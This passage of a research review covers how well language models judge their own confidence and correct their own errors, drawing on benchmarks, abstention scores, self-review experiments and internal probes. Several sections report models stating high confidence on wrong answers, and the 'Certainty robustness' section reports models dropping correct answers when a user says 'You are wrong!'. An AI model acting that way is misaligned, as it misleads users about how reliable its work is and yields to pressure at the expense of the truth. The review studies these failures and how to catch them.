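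| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. This is a demanding comparison, because a guesser who knows that every answer is a guess is perfectly calibrated. Against a constant forecast of their own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did a little better, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. Flash-Lite's scores were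 nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

The best models did much better than their constant forecasts, so their confidence scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer improved on the constant forecast by more than any model did. But there was only one volunteer, and the reported accuracy figures are slightly inconsistent, averaging 66% across the four equally large categories but 70.5% overall. The benchmark therefore gives little basis for saying that models match people in general.

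The mix of questions probably also helped. Suppose a model got every arithmetic and spatial question right and guessed on the other two types. If it stated 100% confidence for the first two types and 25% for the others, its Brier score would be 0.094, better than that of any model tested. Yet it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a type, which a hospital would need if it used the model for one kind of task.

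Still, the scores have improved for reasons other than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Within each generation, the larger model did better.

Even the best models underestimated their accuracy on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, presumably because some of the options were easier to guess than the question writer intended.

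### A hundred open conjectures

A study of research mathematics gave a much worse result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and state the probability for each. Over the next three weeks, several copies of the model tried to settle all 100, with access to the literature and computational software.

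The researchers dropped eight problems that turned out to have been solved already and five with faulty wording. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs checked in the Lean proof language. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
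| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time and far worse than the 0.093 for stating the true success rate of 10.3%. The ratings were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from starting with the highest-rated problems.

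However, nine successes are too few to judge the ranking with much confidence. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.52 to 0.91, and even that is too narrow because it treats the successes as independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so there were about six separate successes.

#### How much of the gap comes from selection?

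Khaitan and colleagues list the selection of problems as a limitation but don't measure its effect. Selection can't produce a gap like this in a calibrated model, which would solve about 60% of the problems it rated at 60% even if it had picked them itself. But when the errors in a model's confidence cancel out on average, selection can turn them into a large error in one direction.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures. It rates 100 of them at 60% and the other 900 at about 4.4%, so its average rating is exactly right. If researchers test only the 100 it rated at 60%, they will find a success rate of 10%, almost the same as in the study. The study's result could therefore come from a model that is overconfident about all conjectures or from one that has no overall bias but rates individual problems badly. To distinguish between the two, researchers would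 need ratings for conjectures that somebody else had chosen, including many rated below 50%.

Asking for 100 problems may also have inflated the model's ratings. If the field doesn't contain 100 suitable problems that the model is likely to solve, the model can complete the list only by overstating its chances. Nearly half of the final problems had ratings between 50% and 59%, just above the minimum. But removing them doesn't shrink the gap between the ratings and the success rate. The other 45 had an average rating of 70%, and the model solved 16% of them.

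The cause matters less to a mathematician who asks a model which problems to work on, because the model will pick the problems in that case too. Khaitan and colleagues found that high ratings often came from a plausible way of reducing the problem to a simpler one, but the model then failed to solve the simpler problem. This happened with the only problem it rated at 90%.

### Wrong answers in a folder of documents

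Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on office work, using 41 questions about a fictional investment firm. The models could search a folder of filings, memos and minutes, and most questions required them to combine several documents. In one condition, the folder held only the relevant documents. In the other, it held all the firm's documents, and accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%, depending on the model. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

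With the full folder, 167 wrong answers came with a numerical confidence, which was 80 or more for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15. These figures depend on the original grader, which rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as a date in a different format. A provisional regrading found fewer wrong answers, and the share with a confidence of 80 or more fell to about half. Sánchez asks readers not to quote either figure without naming the grading behind it. Sánchez works for the company Toryx and plans to test a system that links answers to their sources, so Toryx may have an interest in showing that confidence scores are not enough.

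A high share of confident errors also doesn't prove that the scores are useless, because right answers may have even higher scores. The results for two of the models, again under the original grader, show how much this varies.

| Stated confidence, full folder | Claude Fable 5: right answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 72 of 81 | 96 of 118 |
| 80–89 | 17 of 26 | 1 of 3 |
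| 60–79 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Below 60 | 1 of 6 | none given |

A reviewer who checked only answers with a confidence below 90 would check 37 of Fable 5's answers and catch 14 of its 23 errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer would check five answers and catch four of 26 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence in the top band was 98.4, but only 81% of those answers were right.

A record of when GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of its search allowance would have been more useful for finding its errors than its stated confidence. This happened in about 25 of its 123 attempts, and the model had to answer with what it had. Only 44% of those answers were right, compared with 88% of the others, so checking just those 25 would have caught about 14 of the 26 errors. This is a small sample from one test, but such records are easy to keep.

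Older models showed the same pattern on a Chinese nursing exam. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 on 237 questions. Across all four models, 92% of wrong answers and 99% of right ones were rated 8 or higher. Flagging answers rated below 8 would have flagged very few right answers, but it would have caught only 18 of 224 errors.

### Why harder questions produce more overconfidence

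Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and when judging whether prewritten answers were true. On easier questions about science and reading passages, nearly all were underconfident.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, which let them change difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess.

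| Allowed error | Mean stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true probability rose by 82 points between these two conditions, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. A confidence score that only partly follows difficulty stays closer to the middle than accuracy does, so it is too high when accuracy is very low and too low when accuracy is very high, even without a general tendency toward overconfidence.

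On LifeEval questions, the stated confidence of reasoning models tracked the true probability much more closely than that of other models, with average correlations of 0.94 and 0.48 respectively. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

The hard–easy effect explains part of the contrast between ConfidenceBench and the conjectures. Most ConfidenceBench questions were either easy for a good model or ones it could obviously only guess at. The success rate on the conjectures was about 10%, and the effect predicts strong overconfidence on tasks that hard. Difficulty is also easy to see in LifeEval, since a one-year range is plainly harder to hit than a 20-year range, but the statement of a conjecture doesn't show how hard it is to prove. Reasoning models' better calibration on LifeEval may therefore not carry over to research problems.

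*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) also reports that weaker models are more overconfident, but its evidence is poor. It reports that Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, so the grading probably failed. The reported spread of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores is also larger than is possible for numbers between 0 and 100 with the reported average.

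#### Estimates after the task

People often learn how hard a task was by doing it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and chatbots' ability to do this over two years. In the first of five studies, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the results of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. ChatGPT predicted 66.4% of games correctly and estimated 67.1%. Its weekly estimates missed by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for people. Bard predicted 56.7% correctly and estimated 65.7%.

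ChatGPT's estimate barely changed from week to week, so it may have done well by stating a typical success rate for football forecasts, without much insight into its own predictions.

A later study asked players to identify 20 sketches in a drawing game. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, that Gemini predicted it would identify 10.03 sketches on average and identified 0.93. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified 14.40. People were also overconfident beforehand, but they lowered their estimates after the task. Cash gives the example of a person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident.

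Cash and colleagues suggest a reason. People judge how they did by noticing how hard it was to recall a fact or recognise a picture. A chatbot probably has no such experience, though it can learn from its training text which kinds of task are usually hard. These were free chatbots from 2023 to 2025, and each estimate was a total for a whole task, so the results don't show whether current models can identify which of their answers are wrong.

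### When models can decline to answer

A model can say that it doesn't know instead of giving a number for its confidence. Most popular tests give no credit for this, but some benchmarks measure abstention directly, and they show large differences between models with the same knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama declined to answer more often, and 30% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

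Declining too often makes a model less useful. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions in the same test. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates useful abstentions from needless ones by including both questions a model should decline and questions it should answer. Among small open models, Qwen3-8B declined all of the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered, so a model can reduce needless abstentions without giving up most of the useful ones.

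The effect of reasoning is less clear. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. It can also be true that reasoning models are better at stating their confidence, because a model may give a low number when the prompt requires one and still answer when it doesn't. In ConfidenceBench, the Claude models almost never refused a question and expressed doubt through lower numbers.

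#### A score that penalises wrong answers

The best-known index of this kind is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its original version had 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. As *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows, the prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the score as

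$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so by the confidence-target rule, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

When the index appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score on the original questions later rose to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, corrected others and added new ones, so scores since then are not comparable with earlier ones.

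Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The gap between the two numbers means that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which leaves about 9% for abstentions and partly correct answers. So when Fable 5.2 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, even though the prompt had invited it to decline.

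Artificial Analysis calls this last share the hallucination rate, and two Gemini 4 models lead with 4%. One weakness of the measure is that a model can score zero by declining every question. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%), but it is a very small model that presumably declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

As with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. A more cautious model that got 60% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and declined the rest, would score 58 on the index, compared with Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the cautious model would score 54 and Fable 5.2 about 43.

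## Experiments that ask language models to find their own mistakes

A low confidence score shows a reviewer which answers to check, but not what is wrong with them. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) obtained such a score from five open models with a yes-or-no version of Kadavath and colleagues' self-check. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 on maths and trivia questions. But a doctor who receives a summary with a low score still has to reread all of it. A model that could point to the false sentence, or correct it, would save much more work.

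Detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model could correct errors it hadn't detected because reviewing an answer often means solving the problem again, which sometimes gives a different answer.

Experiments on self-correction differ mainly in what information the model receives. It may receive nothing new, the location of the error, its own error presented as someone else's, a user's objection, or a critique from a tool or a second model.

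### Reviewing an answer with no new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, often because it switched to another plausible option.

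Huang and colleagues traced several of the gains reported in earlier papers to the experimental design. Some experiments used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday questions rose to 89.7%, but random guessing would also raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Another experiment gave fuller instructions for the review than for the first answer. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 instead of 53.0, and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

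The effect of a review depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each there are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

where *A* is the initial accuracy, *R* is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, initially got 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems right. The review repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled only 31 of the right ones (2.5%), but that still left four fewer right answers than before. With the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would gain about nine percentage points. (Many of Phi's reasoning texts hit a length limit before they were finished, so the rates could be different without one.)

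Zhang tested 29 open models. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. So the accuracy losses seen in 2023 are no longer typical on every kind of task. Some of the large gains should be treated with caution, though. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the maths problems, but a poor setup for its first answers probably explains much of that gain, since two models half its size scored 86% and 92% on the same test in Xie and colleagues' study. The review still changed 19% of Llama's right answers to wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B could keep or change each answer, but it corrected none of its 786 wrong ones.

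The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five review instructions with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least. With more forceful instructions to switch answers, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones increased even more.

#### When the answer is easy to check

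Reviews work much better when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that satisfied them. Finding these values takes a search, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. After Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On average, the review removed 66% of the five models' errors on this task.

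The same model gained nothing on difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, where the review corrected 12.75 of every 100 answers and changed 13.25 from right to wrong. On expert-level questions, only 11 of every 100 first answers were right, and the review made 8.5 of those wrong while correcting 11 others. The model dropped about three-quarters of its right answers, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

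Some of the gains may also come simply from having another attempt. Huang and colleagues tested this for a related method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% on school maths, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not compare their reviews with voting that used the same amount of computation.

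Repeating the review helps less each time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sends an answer back for correction whenever the model judges it wrong. Those judgements were 70% to 87% accurate in every round, but the model increasingly rejected correct answers. This is partly a selection effect. An answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so the correct answers that remain are ones the model has already wrongly rejected or has only just produced.

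### Giving the model the location of the error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, separated finding a mistake from correcting it. They had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For most of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

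In one solution, "hypochlorite" disappears from a list at the fourth step and returns at the fifth. The final order is right, so checking only the answer would miss the faulty step. Asking the model about each step separately found more mistakes, but it also produced more false alarms on solutions with no mistakes, because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

When Tyen and colleagues gave the models the true location of a mistake, the models corrected many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong. This supports their view that finding the mistake is the main obstacle. However, giving the location also reveals that there is a mistake, which a model reviewing its own work has to judge for itself.

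In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a correct solution for comparison. But *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that models located their own errors better when they wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

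### The same error under another name

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model usually corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when the user wrote it, but when its own reply began with that error, it often stopped there without correcting it.

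Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

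Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with errors from elsewhere. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the original 14 models by 89%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of its own errors, and from 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89%.

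These figures overstate what the same trick would achieve in ordinary use. Every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Most of the errors had also been inserted deliberately. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models therefore leave some real mistakes uncorrected because they don't recognise them as worth correcting, but for most real mistakes there is no evidence that the model could have identified the error.

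Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into the step-by-step reasoning of a range of open models and found that the models often recovered, including some that weren't trained in long reasoning. They suggest that reasoning training strengthens an existing ability, which fits the effect of "Wait".

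### Challenges from the user

Users often question an answer without giving a reason. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!" They then counted how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many right answers it abandoned.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": corrected | "Are you sure?": abandoned | "You are wrong!": corrected | "You are wrong!": abandoned |
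|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned over half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but abandoned 71% of them when told it was wrong. Each model corrected only a few wrong answers in either case, so most of these changes reflect giving in to pressure. Saadat and Nemzer attribute this to training on human preferences, which can reward agreeing with the user.

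It follows that a changed answer is not a dependable sign of an error. For Gemini, seven of the nine changes to or from a right answer after "Are you sure?" were corrections, so a change would be a useful flag, although it would miss most of Gemini's 31 errors. For GPT-5.2, only six of 78 were corrections. (The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.)

Saadat and Nemzer also conclude that Gemini's stated confidence is well calibrated, but their measure can't show this. It adds the stated confidence for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. Gemini scored 13,795, and it would have scored 13,800 if it had stated 100 every time.

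### Cross-examination by a second model

A second model can ask for reasons instead of merely expressing doubt. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adapted an idea from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover has to convince a weaker but sceptical verifier. Their protocol, prover–verifier deliberation, works as follows:

1. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five separately checkable claims and a short argument.
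2. The verifier reads this case, but not the prover's private reasoning. It accepts the case, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier has not accepted after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.
4. An answer passes only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The system flags all other answers.

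The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The last column below is calculated from the reported accuracy and coverage.

| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Residual error rate | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both roles | 1 | 63% | 16.1% | about 52% |
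| Haiku verifies | about 3 | 77% | 15.8% | about 47% |
| Haiku verifies and must challenge at least once | about 6 | 65% | 10.1% | about 68% |
| Eight Sonnet answers all agree | 8 | 72% | 8.5% | about 63% |

The three-call version of the protocol had nearly twice the residual error rate of eight-sample agreement, so Sedoc and colleagues are too generous to it when they describe the protocol as comparable at a fraction of the cost. The six-call version came close, and half of its calls went to the smaller model. With only 198 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

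The two methods catch partly different errors. Eight-sample agreement passed 12 wrong answers, and the six-call protocol flagged eight of them. Of the answers that passed both tests, 3.7% were wrong. These answers covered 54% of the questions, and running both tests took about 14 calls per question.

The protocol needs a competent verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku passed were right, compared with 22.3% of those it flagged. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier did better, but 41% of the answers that passed were still wrong. Sedoc and colleagues regard a reversal like Haiku's as a warning that users can get without ground truth, but users would need the right answers to notice it.

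### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 30% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two reviewers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose misses have a correlation of ρ:

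$$\text{both miss} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With two miss rates of 30%, this comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and each was wrong about 30% of the time. At that correlation, the formula gives a 17% chance that two models are both wrong, so a second reviewer would miss nearly twice as many errors as an independent one.

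Adding more models helps little. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For nine models, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. However, the label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

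Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A model that grades others by its own answers will mark a shared mistake as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models weaker than themselves.

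Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about twice the rate predicted from the correlations. Because software graded the answers, a faulty answer key or an unexpected answer format could account for some of the 17.

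Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a reviewer from a different company, a common remedy, made little difference. They had pairs of models judge the same claims, and they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital would do better to test candidate reviewers on labelled cases than to choose one by its maker.

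Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the reverse must be wrong about one of them. In the models' written verdicts, contradictions like this revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining cases, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right.

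### Checks outside the model

Checking a model's output with a compiler or proof checker, or against a source document, can catch errors that a second model would share, because the result doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. A compiler tests whether a program follows the rules of its language, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. In the study of open conjectures, Lean checked GPT-5.6's proofs, so the count of solved problems didn't depend on the model's own confidence. Compilers and proof checkers also usually report where the failure occurred, which Tyen and colleagues found was the information models needed most.

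The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an error comes from a gap in what the model knows, internal review cannot supply the missing fact, but a retrieved document can. The essay *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) goes further, arguing that self-correction is genuine only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact. This is too strict, since models corrected most of their errors on the logical formulas without any tool, using a definite test that they could carry out themselves.

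Outside checks catch only some errors. A program can compile and still calculate the wrong dose, and a proof can be valid for a statement that doesn't express the intended problem. Comparing a summary with the patient's notes can expose an unsupported sentence but won't reveal omissions, and the comparison may require a language model that misreads the notes in the same way as the model that wrote the summary.

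## Experiments that read or train a model's internal confidence

A language model may give poor confidence scores because it has no information about its errors, or because its internal state contains that information but its answers don't reflect it. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, boosted trees could extract the relevant information from the model's internal state. If the internal state also contains information about errors, researchers could read it directly or train the model to report it.

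### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To build one, researchers have the model answer many questions, save the activations for each answer, mark the answers right or wrong, and usually fit a logistic regression:

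$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe is therefore a structured model whose inputs are activations instead of the fields in a patient's record. It adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

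In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had models answer questions, check their answers and then correct them. They examined the activations at the line break just after each answer. Stated confidence was a much better predictor than token confidence of which errors a model would detect, and the activations added information that stated confidence lacked. The activations also predicted which errors the model could correct, while no measure based on its outputs did.

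But a probe can predict errors without detecting the model's confidence. If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, a probe could predict many of its errors just by detecting the topic. To test whether the model itself uses a signal, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the model's information about its answer, the signal at the line break restored its ability to detect errors, which showed that the model was using that signal.

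### The default "I don't know"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside a model that indicate whether it recognises the person or thing in a question, such as an athlete or a film. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split the model's activations into many separate features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They fitted the autoencoders to a base model, but changing the recognition features also changed when the chat version refused to answer. The researchers suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had.

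Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such a signal works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question activates a circuit that makes Claude reply that it doesn't have enough information. A "known entity" feature switches that circuit off when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so Claude answers, but the circuit stays on for the unknown Michael Batkin, and Claude declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, Claude quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

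The same thing sometimes happens without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" feature can switch off the default refusal, and Claude then makes up an answer. The signal therefore measures familiarity with the subject, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact. It might well fail, for example, on a question about a rare side effect of a common drug.

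This account explains some confident errors, but the method is far from practical for flagging them. Anthropic estimates that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what a model learns when trained to report its chances of answering correctly. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on medicine, arithmetic and various academic subjects. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

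The researchers then trained a copy of each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict that probability from the question and options alone. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so a user would need both versions. They held out whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

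Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their true accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. The first figure is probably too low to be a fair baseline, because the researchers gave the instruction-tuned models plain text instead of their usual chat format. The two figures also come from different methods, since the models wrote their confidence as a number before training and a probe produced the score afterward. Still, the trained scores clearly contained a lot of information about accuracy.

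#### Accuracy and consistency

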